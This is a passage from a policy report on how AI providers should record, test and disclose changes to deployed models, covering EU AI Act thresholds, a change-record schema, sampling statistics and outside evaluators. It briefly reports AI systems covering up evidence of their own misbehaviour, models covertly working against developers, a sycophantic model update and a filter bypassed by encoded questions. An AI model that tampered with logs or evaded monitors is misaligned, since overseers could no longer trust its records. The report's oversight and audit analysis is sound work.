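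The vendor may not know about the router. CERRE finds that the Act largely does not cover how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about modifications. The Act does require suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider of a high-risk system needs, and the Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A careful vendor would use that agreement to require a pinned snapshot and advance notice of changes.

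### Small changes that add up

Suppose that, at the first assessment, the tool shortlists 80% of qualified applicants under 50 and 79% of those over 50, a gap of 1 percentage point. Each monthly update widens the gap by 0.4 points. The vendor compares every version with the previous one and treats a change of less than 1 point in the gap as insignificant. Every update passes, but after a year the gap is 5.8 points. If the vendor had compared each version with the one it originally assessed, the third update would have failed, because the gap had by then widened by 1.2 points.

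The definition of a substantial modification refers to "a change", which doesn't settle whether a series of changes counts as one. The vendor might still be breaking the Act's requirements on bias and accuracy, but it would find out only if it compared the current model with the original. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could consider checking periodically whether several minor updates together amount to a substantial modification. The Code of Practice already has a similar measure for models with systemic risk. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed.

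Small changes can also add up across separate systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery. Its scores feed a second system that advises on anaesthetic doses and a third that monitors patients on the ward for deterioration. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the ward monitor may set its alarms wrongly even though nobody has modified it. No single system has had a substantial modification, and a check limited to one provider's updates would probably miss the problem.

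### How high should the threshold be?

CERRE argues that a low threshold would discourage companies from improving their systems, because each improvement might create new compliance work. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series containing the analysis, and they would benefit from a high threshold, but the argument has merit. The definition covers changes that "affect" compliance, not only those that make it worse. Under a literal reading, an unplanned fix that made a hiring tool fairer could require a reassessment. If the provider had to finish the reassessment before releasing the fix, the unfair version would remain in use in the meantime.

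The argument from cost is weaker. CERRE itself points out that, under the EU's general guidance on product rules, a company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. Reassessing a prompt edit could therefore take much less work than the original assessment.

A high threshold also has drawbacks. The provider may be wrong about which changes matter, as OpenAI was when it expected the GPT-4o update to have a subtle effect. Any threshold can also distort decisions about changes that fall close to it. A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start will stay exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company with an exempt hiring tool will have a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make the tool safer, or to describe the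 redesign as minor.

Most arguments for a high threshold are about reassessment, which can take months. They are weak arguments against recording changes, since an engineer can log a prompt edit in a few minutes. A law could require reassessment only for major changes and still require providers to record every change, along with their reasons for treating any change as minor. If an authority later suspected that the hiring tool had drifted, it could test the current version against the first and trace the differences through all 12 updates.

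## What should a change record for an AI model contain?

A law that required AI providers to record every change would still have to specify what each entry should contain. Existing rules mostly leave this open. The EU AI Act requires a description of "relevant changes" to high-risk systems, and NIST's voluntary framework recommends change management, but neither lists what to record. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI, requires organisations to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones, but lets them decide what form the record takes.

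Providers' own changelogs don't supply the missing information. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine companies publish a changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) use it to describe how an existing model's behaviour changed. Two companies flag safety-relevant changes, and two publish the log in a machine-readable format.

Researchers have proposed parts of a fuller record. Caputo's proposed dossier for government agencies includes a change log covering retraining, new data sources and the reasons for them, and it identifies who can authorise a change. Abraham and Bucknall count an update as silent unless the provider links it to a named version and an effective date. In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) proposed a report of the kinds of input on which an update made a model better or worse. They had found release notes too vague to be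 useful. One from Microsoft, for example, listed only "general performance and AI quality improvements".

### The fields

Combining these proposals with the rules for vehicles and trading software gives a record with twelve fields. None of the proposals contains all twelve, and "synthesis" marks the parts that come from none of them.

| Field | Why a reader needs it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration identifier | To match a log entry or test result to what was running | Abraham and Bucknall |
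| Predecessor | To know what to compare the new version with | EU AI Act |
| Parts changed, with the old and new text or settings | To judge the change without relying on a summary | Caputo; synthesis for the exact text |
| Purpose and expected effect | To tell intended differences from side effects | Caputo |
| Approver | To know who can explain the decision | Caputo; EU trading rules |
| Start and end times | To place a conversation before, during or after the change | Abraham and Bucknall for the start; synthesis for the end |
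| Share of traffic | To work out who had the new version during a gradual rollout | Synthesis |
| Tests run | To see which behaviours nobody tested | UN vehicle rules |
| Measured differences | To see how much the change mattered, and for which uses | Eyuboglu and colleagues |
| Known limits | To avoid reading too much into the tests | OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update |
| Earlier findings affected | To know which published results still hold | UN vehicle rules; synthesis for the public notice |
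| Rollback | To know how to restore the old version, and what result would require it | Synthesis |

The identifier is technically easy to provide. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, so a tester who saves the hash can later check that the same version is still running.

A change record should include when the change ended, because some changes last only a few days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports the results of asking several chatbots the same questions every day. On several days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its other answers changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 answered markedly more neutrally on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The researchers could establish the dates but not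 what Anthropic had done. Someone who ran a single test on one of those days would have had no reason to think the result was unusual.

The purpose and expected effect of a change are useful only if staff write them down before release, because afterwards they can easily describe whatever happened as the plan.

### Three classes of change

Some entries need more evidence than others, because a provider can't run the same tests for a spelling correction as for a retrained model. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a full re-evaluation after a large shift in capabilities or refusals, and updated documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour. A change to a component such as the system prompt, the router or a filter would require an entry in a disclosed log.

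The component trigger is a good rule for deciding what to log, but not how much to test. Correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt probably has no effect, whereas Claude Code's instruction to be brief lowered a test score by 3%. The classes below, which are a synthesis, are therefore based on how the provider expects the change to affect the model's answers.

| Class | Expected effect | Evidence before full release | Example |
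|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None beyond the usual variation between runs | A written reason and a short comparison of old and new answers | Adding servers of the same kind |
| Targeted | A change only in behaviours that the provider names in advance | Tests of those behaviours, and tests for changes elsewhere | A prompt edit about one subject |
| Broad | A change that the provider can't confine, or one in how the model handles serious risks | A rerun of the system card's tests, the opinions of human testers, and a gradual release with monitoring | Retraining |

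Caputo's test for a "material" change can help when choosing a change's class. The test is based on whether an update alters outcomes, the factors behind them, the treatment of particular groups or the system's basic architecture. For example, an update that raised a benefits agency's approval rate for younger claimants and lowered it for older ones would be a broad change, even if the overall rate stayed at 60%.

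The provider also has to decide how large a difference counts. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change in some measure that exceeds a threshold, which can depend on the measure and the setting. A provider might accept a 5-percentage-point change in how often answers include a list, but only a 1-point fall in the share of replies about self-harm that are acceptable. It should set these limits before it sees the results, because a team that wants to launch can find reasons to accept almost any result.

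A change's class is a prediction of how large its effect will be, and it may be wrong, as OpenAI's expectations were for the sycophantic GPT-4o update. If tests or complaints show a larger effect than predicted, the provider should raise the class, run the missing tests and leave the original prediction visible. A company that calls most of its changes neutral to save work would then build up a public record of wrong predictions.

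A busy service may make dozens of changes a day, but software can fill in much of each record. Deployment software already has the identifier, the predecessor, the times and the share of traffic, and it can compare two prompts line by line. Staff would have to write only the purpose, the expected effect and the limits. Some edits, such as adding a citation to a model's documentation, need no entry. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) sorts the edits that developers make to models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, into categories that range from such additions to changes in a model's structure. A provider could also group a day's neutral changes into one entry, as long as it keeps each identifier and time.

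### Emergency fixes

Record-keeping must not delay an urgent repair, such as OpenAI's late-night edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, so an emergency fix needs the same record in a different order. Before release, software saves the old configuration and the time, and an authorised person writes one line about the problem. This should take a minute or two, and it preserves the evidence that a hurried engineer is most likely to overwrite. Within a day, the provider adds the purpose, the approver and the share of users affected. Within a week, it runs the tests for the appropriate class of change and then keeps, revises or withdraws the fix. The sequence and deadlines are this report's synthesis, and a regulator might reasonably choose others.

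The later tests are still worth running, because people make mistakes under pressure, as Knight Capital's staff did. A provider might also call ordinary changes emergencies to avoid testing them first. Requiring a second person to confirm each emergency within a day would discourage this. Making emergency changes expire automatically would be more dangerous, because it could bring back the original fault.

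### Measuring a change in behaviour

The basic method is to put the same questions to the old and new configurations and compare the answers. Some of the questions should stay fixed for years, so the provider can also compare today's model with the one in the system card. But a provider that always uses the same questions may tune its model to them, even unintentionally. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use questions that the provider hasn't seen, although they don't expect either to remove the problem.

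Scores on a rotating set of test questions aren't comparable from month to month, because one month's questions may be harder than another's. The provider can solve this by testing both the old and new versions of the model on each fresh set, but only if it has kept the old version in working order.

Tests aimed at the purpose of a change will miss its side effects. *What's the Difference?* (2025) compared an older and a newer GPT model on the same story-writing prompt. A breakfast of oatmeal appeared in 61% of the newer model's stories about a Dr. Li and in none of the older model's. This difference is harmless, but nobody would have thought to test for it. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports a difference that might matter more to programmers. When given Python code with doctests, which are small tests written inside the code's documentation, Anthropic's Haiku 3 kept all of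 them, Haiku 3.5 deleted every one, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again.

A record should give a separate result for each behaviour, because averages can hide side effects too. Eyuboglu and colleagues examined six updates to commercial language and image models and found 63 cases in which an update improved performance overall but made it worse on one kind of input. Between 2020 and 2022, Google's image service became 17.7 percentage points less accurate at tagging people in black-and-white photographs, which would matter to a newspaper with an old picture archive. In an early run of Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice, the model's score on questions about self-interest fell by about 18 points, while its overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change.

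Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a direct test for side effects. Before training, the developer describes the inputs on which the update may change the model's decisions, and publishes a hash of the description so that nobody can redraw it later. After training, both versions answer ordinary questions from outside that scope, and the developer measures the leakage, λ:

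λ = P(new decision ≠ old decision | question outside the declared scope)

The test checks only whether the two versions give the same answers, so it can be run without knowing the right ones. Rounding causes some disagreement, so the developer first measures how often the old version gives different answers to the same input.

When Usama and Qadir fine-tuned models for a subject or a policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared scope. One medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points but changed 9.9% of the decisions there, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have seen a slight improvement. They could reduce this leakage by also training the new model to match the old one's decisions on a wide range of prompts, though one of two models lost part of a small improvement in medicine as a result. After this training, a few hundred to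 a few thousand questions were enough to certify that leakage was below 5%.

The method works for multiple-choice answers and similar decisions, but not yet for open conversation. When Usama and Qadir kept a model the same and only grouped its requests into different batches, 11% to 21% of its chat replies changed in substance. No update passed the test for chat replies. A chatbot's provider could still measure simpler things, such as how many replies give a dose or refer the user to a pharmacist.

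Test sets don't cover failures that nobody has imagined. Staff can partly allow for this by recording testers' doubts under known limits, even doubts as vague as those about GPT-4o's tone. The entry should also stay open after release so that staff can add complaints and monitoring results.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a model completes 80% of its tasks, and the provider wants to be able to detect a fall to 77%. If it tests the two versions on separate sets of n tasks, the formula used for Claude Code's brevity instruction gives, at the same 5% level and 80% power:

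n = 2.8² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900 tasks per version

The 2.8 is the number of standard errors the fall has to span, which is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many tasks.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. Its 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones would.

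Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, because some tasks are hard for both and others easy for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison. Only the flips matter, meaning tasks that one version completes and the other doesn't. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If b tasks go from success to failure and c go the other way, b and c should be about equal when the model has not become worse, like heads and tails. With a flip rate of f, the number of tasks is:

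n ≈ 2.8² × f / 0.03²

For quantised models and other optimised copies, f is around 10%, so about 870 tasks are enough. If the success rate really had fallen by 3 points, about 57 of these tasks would go from success to failure and 30 from failure to success. A retrained model will probably differ more from its predecessor. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's own score. Here that variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which gives about 1,400 tasks.

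Wang also found that most of the remaining noise usually comes from the models' varying answers rather than the choice of questions. The provider can therefore reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because that changes the behaviour being measured.

The numbers in a change record entry can look more certain than they are. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. An entry should give a range for every difference and the number of behaviours the provider tested, since more tests produce more false alarms.

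A record that reports "no change" also needs an uncertainty range. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points, so finding no change with it would be weak evidence that refusals had stayed the same. Even a narrow range accounts only for chance variation, not for whether the questions resemble what users ask.

### A completed entry

Heron is an invented assistant. Its system prompt told it to refer every question about medicines to a pharmacist, and users with simple questions complained. The provider edited one sentence of the prompt, having decided beforehand that it would not accept a fall of more than 2 points in acceptable replies to people who might be at risk of an overdose.

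| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration identifier | heron-2-c318 (weights W12, prompt P41, filters F9, router R6, serving software S77) |
| Predecessor | heron-2-c317 |
| Parts changed | System prompt. Old: "Refer questions about medicines to a pharmacist." New: "Answer general questions about non-prescription medicines. Refer users to a pharmacist or doctor if they mention pregnancy, an illness or another medicine." |
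| Purpose and expected effect | Fewer needless referrals, with no change on other subjects. Class: targeted; raised to broad on 10 November |
| Approver | Head of product safety, 2 November 2026 |
| Start and end times | 3 November 2026, 09:00 UTC; still in use |
| Share of traffic | 10% of app users from 3 November and all of them from 5 November, 14:00 UTC; no API customers |
| Tests run | 1,000 questions about non-prescription medicines and 1,200 that hint at overdose or self-harm. Added 10 November after complaints: 80 questions about herbal supplements. Both versions answered every question |
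| Measured differences (95% range) | Needless referrals: 41.2% to 9.6%, down 31.6 points (28.5 to 34.7). Acceptable replies on overdose and self-harm: 97.0% to 96.5%, a change of −0.5 points (−1.4 to +0.4); with reasoning off, −0.7 points (−1.8 to +0.4). Direct answers about supplements: 19% to 55%, up 36 points (25 to 48) |
| Known limits | English only; single questions, not long conversations. One tester found the new answers "a bit brisk" |
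| Earlier findings affected | System card, section 4: the referral rate is out of date. Section 5, on self-harm: retested. Other sections: rerun due by 17 November |
| Rollback | Restore prompt P40, which took four minutes in a trial. Do so if monitoring shows a fall of more than 2 points in acceptable replies on overdose |

The ranges for overdose and self-harm both exclude a 2-point fall, so the edit met the provider's limit. Nobody expected the result for supplements, since the new sentence doesn't mention them. It matters because some supplements, such as St John's wort, interact with many medicines. It also showed that the provider had misjudged how widely the edit would affect the model, so the entry moved up a class and the provider had to rerun the rest of the card's tests.

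People who read Heron's system card may never look at the change record, so the card needs a notice of its own. On 10 November, it would read:

> Heron's system prompt changed on 3 November 2026 for 10% of app users and on 5 November for the rest (change record heron-2-c318). API customers still have the old prompt. The referral rate is about 10% with the new prompt, down from the 41% reported in section 4. New tests of the replies on self-harm in section 5 ruled out a fall of more than 2 points. Heron also answers more questions about herbal supplements directly, which the provider did not intend. The provider is rerunning the tests in the other sections and will report the results by 17 November.

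A provider can write a notice this precise only if the card identifies the version it describes. Of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Anthropic gave an identifier that developers could use to request the tested model, and even its card included some results from other internal versions. The notice also leaves the old 41% in place because it is still correct for the earlier prompt, and anyone investigating a conversation from October will need it.

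## Who should keep the records, and who should see them?

How far others can rely on a record depends partly on who keeps it. Heron's change record includes a result about herbal supplements that embarrasses the provider, which wrote the record. If the provider has the only copy, it could delete that line before a lawyer asked for it. There are four candidates for keeping the record.

| Custodian | What it can observe | Reason to omit or alter entries | Cost | Security |
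|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Every part it runs, including changes it never announced | Strong: lawsuits, fines and bad publicity | Low, because software writes most entries | Often well funded, but one breach could expose millions of users |
| Deployer | Its own requests and the answers it got | Strong if it may be at fault | Low for text | Varies; a small clinic may have no security staff |
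| Independent body | What the provider lets it see | Weak, unless it depends on the provider for money or access | High, because experts have to read the records | One more target for thieves |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Weak, though it may want to hide its own mistakes | High, and paid by taxpayers | One more target, and a surveillance risk if it holds people's chats |

The provider has to make the main record because only its software can identify which weights, prompt and filters produced an answer. Other people need some protection against later edits, whether by dishonest staff or by AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. It argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical. If a company's AI agents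 can write to its logs, the company needs a copy that the agents can't reach.

An independent body could hold that copy, but it would have to defend it. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident and called both near misses. A similar attack on an organisation that stored several companies' weights could do far more damage.

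It would be safer for an outside body to hold only digests, the short fingerprints of files. If an investigator asks for the April prompt, they can use the digest to check whether the provider has handed over the same text. A digest can't restore a deleted file, but it proves that the file existed. Of the four, only a regulator could order a company to preserve evidence and punish it for destroying any. These strengths suggest that the provider should keep the full record, the deployer should keep its own log, an independent body should hold digests and inspect samples, and a regulator should step in when someone refuses to cooperate.

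### What a deployer can record without help

A hospital that drafts discharge letters with a chatbot can keep many records without asking the provider. For each letter, it can save the time, the model name it requested and the name returned, its own system prompt, the settings, the patient's notes, any search results its own tools fetched, the draft and the doctor's corrections. It can also run a fixed set of invented cases through the chatbot every week and save the answers.

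Storing all this costs little, though protecting patients' data would cost much more. At 10,000 letters a day and 20 kilobytes each, the log would grow by 73 gigabytes a year. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storage would cost about $1.50 a month by the end of the first year.

Only the provider knows which weights ran, what hidden instructions the model received, whether a router or filter intervened, whether the hospital was part of an A/B test, and why anything changed. The model name in the hospital's log is only what the provider reported. When Together AI redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a newer one in January 2026, a customer who logged only the requested name would have recorded the wrong model. Weekly tests could have shown roughly when the answers changed, so the customer could have asked Together AI about a particular week.

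The hospital's log is also a check on the provider's. If a patient receives a dangerous dose, both organizations have a reason to slant their accounts, since the hospital would prefer the fault to be in the model and the provider would prefer it to be in the hospital's prompt. If each keeps its own copy of the exchange, neither can alter its copy without creating a mismatch.

### Three levels of access

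A change record contains some details that anyone could safely read and others that only an investigator should see. Three tiers would cover most needs:

| Tier | Who gets access | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Anyone | The identifier, dates, share of traffic, purpose, measured effects and earlier findings affected |
| Customer detail | Deployers, and users for their own chats | The configuration identifier behind each of their requests, and advance notice of planned changes |
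| Confidential access | Auditors and investigators | The exact old and new text, internal reasons, relevant logs and a way to run old versions |

The middle tier can't include secrets, because a competitor or an attacker can become a customer by buying a subscription. The extra detail in this tier should therefore be about the customer's own requests.

Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold training methods but a weak one to withhold the date of a change. They are also a fairly weak reason to withhold a system prompt, since xAI has stayed in business while publishing Grok's. A provider that wants to keep its prompt secret can describe an edit's purpose and effect in the public notice and show the wording only to auditors.

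The details of security fixes should be published after a delay. Suppose Heron's provider finds that people can get past a filter by writing their questions in a simple code. Publishing the details before the repair was fully rolled out would teach more people the trick. The provider could instead announce immediately when the filter changed and promise the details within 90 days, a common limit in software security. It would also publish a cryptographic digest of the full entry, so that others could later check that the entry hadn't been rewritten in the meantime. A researcher measuring refusals that week would still have the date of the change, which they need most.

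Privacy is mainly a concern for the logs, because a conversation about an overdose may identify the patient even after the provider removes the name. The old and new wording of a prompt reveals nothing about a patient. An auditor checking only how often Heron gives a dose could get counts from the provider's software and read a small sample in a secure room. An investigator looking into one patient's injury needs only that patient's transcript.

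The weakness of confidential access is that everyone else has to trust the people who get it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if they rest on opaque judgement, and that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. She is writing about loss of control over AI, where methods of measurement are unsettled. Change records are easier to verify. For example, an auditor can check the claim "This prompt went live at 09:00 on 3 November" against a server.

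### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have recently begun to test confidential access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with tools similar to those its own risk assessment teams use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to redact sensitive information in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

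Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the terms allowed it to redact anything and veto publication. Later terms gave it narrower power over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research, but it used that power much more heavily. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The terms let METR disclose that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

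Readers still learned something they couldn't have learned from Anthropic alone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up of its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out this uncertainty. A public notice of a change could mislead in the same way if it gave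 a single score and left the range in the confidential file.

METR (2026) also reviewed the redactions in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted text and judged the cuts against four criteria, including their scope. Readers who can't see the missing text can at least find out whether an outsider thought the cuts were fair.

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, whose staff will work inside the company on agreed subjects. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

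| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to checkpoints, training and test outputs, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |
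| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

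Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that staff changed a filter without recording it. A dated entry in the deployment software would let Apollo establish this independently, so good records make evaluators less dependent on the company.

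NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot and that this might prevent a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

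Anthropic's programme has critics too. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. It points out that METR shares a research centre with staff from AI labs, has too few people and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR's willingness to publish disagreements and list redactions is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't address Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority, which banks don't have over their examiners. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to suggest by 15 December how governments could help, for example by paying for evaluators and protecting their independence.

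So far, these arrangements do little to cover changes after release. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Anthropic's commitment is broader and includes reporting incidents and checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, but METR's published work under it has been about research speed. The evaluators have reasons to look at earlier stages. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final checkpoint before release misses dangers that arise while a company is using a model internally. Such testing also misses any changes the company makes after release.

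METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has a more suitable format because it assesses whole companies periodically rather than one model at its launch. During such an assessment, an evaluator could quickly check a changelog by picking 30 random changes from the deployment software and looking for each one in the published record. If the provider had left out 10% of its changes, the sample would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one omitted change. The evaluator has to draw the sample from the deployment software because the changelog doesn't contain the omitted changes.

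### What to keep

No custodian can keep everything, so someone has to decide which records are worth keeping, a task archivists call appraisal. Size and privacy matter most in that decision, and they suggest different rules for different records.

Prompts, settings and change records take up little space and contain almost nothing personal, so a provider has no good reason ever to delete them. The same is true of test results, if the provider keeps the model's answers as well as the scores. Chen and colleagues could correct their finding about GPT-4's coding only because they had the programs it wrote.

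Weights are large but not very expensive to store. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, which costs about $40 a month to store at the price used for the hospital's log. A provider that kept 1,750 checkpoints of that size a year, as Cursor might at its fastest pace, would pay $70,000 a month by the end of the first year. Keeping one a week would reduce this to about $2,000. Running an old model costs more than storing it, because it ties up chips that could be serving customers, though an investigator may need it for only a few hours.

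The software around the model is worth keeping too. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said in remarks reported by EconoTimes that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the program that turns it into an agent, and that a better program could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

Deciding what to keep is hardest for user logs, because they are both the best evidence of what happened and the most private records. A provider could delete most of them on a fixed schedule but keep any that someone has complained about or that a court or regulator has asked for.

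### Weights of retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models the company puts to significant internal use from then on. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, research on older models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Since Anthropic gives each new set of weights a new identifier, the commitment should cover every snapshot a developer could have pinned.

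Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights doesn't include access for anyone outside the company. Anthropic said that the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which paying users could still choose after its retirement in January 2026. An investigator who needs another retired model would have to persuade Anthropic to run it or get a court order.

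The commitment also covers only weights. Someone investigating the forgetful Claude Code sessions of March 2026 would not find the caching fault in the stored weights of Opus 4.6, because it was in a particular version of the Claude Code program. The commitment leaves open what would happen to the weights if Anthropic went bankrupt. Software customers sometimes deal with this risk through escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the code and releases it if the supplier fails. A third party holding weights would need security as good as Anthropic's.

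### The New York Times v. OpenAI

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to train models that could reproduce them. ChatGPT's logs could show how often it reproduced articles, but OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. The publishers suing OpenAI argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats, which OpenAI called speculation.

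On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers whose contracts required OpenAI to keep no data. Hundreds of millions of people with no part in the case could delete their conversations, but OpenAI would still have to keep them. OpenAI objected that the order would make it break its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

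The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted chats. Judge Wang approved the agreement in October 2025, and the duty ended as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, so chats that people had deleted that summer were not erased as they had expected. In a separate dispute, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

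A sample was a sensible choice for this kind of claim. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one chat out of 100,000, a random sample of 20 million chats would contain about 200 examples, enough to estimate the rate well. But a sample would be of little use to a family like the Raines, who need one person's conversations. A provider that kept a random 1% of deleted chats would have a 1% chance of still having any particular one.

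As a compromise, the provider could erase a deleted chat but keep a receipt with the time, the configuration identifier and a digest of the text. As with a secret prompt, the provider would add a random number before computing the digest, then give the number to the user and erase its own copy. A user who had saved the chat and the number could later prove that the text was genuine and find out which configuration had produced it. A user who had saved nothing could still learn which version had answered, but could not recover the text. A receipt linked to an account might still count as personal data, so the provider would need a lawful reason to keep it and a date for erasing it.
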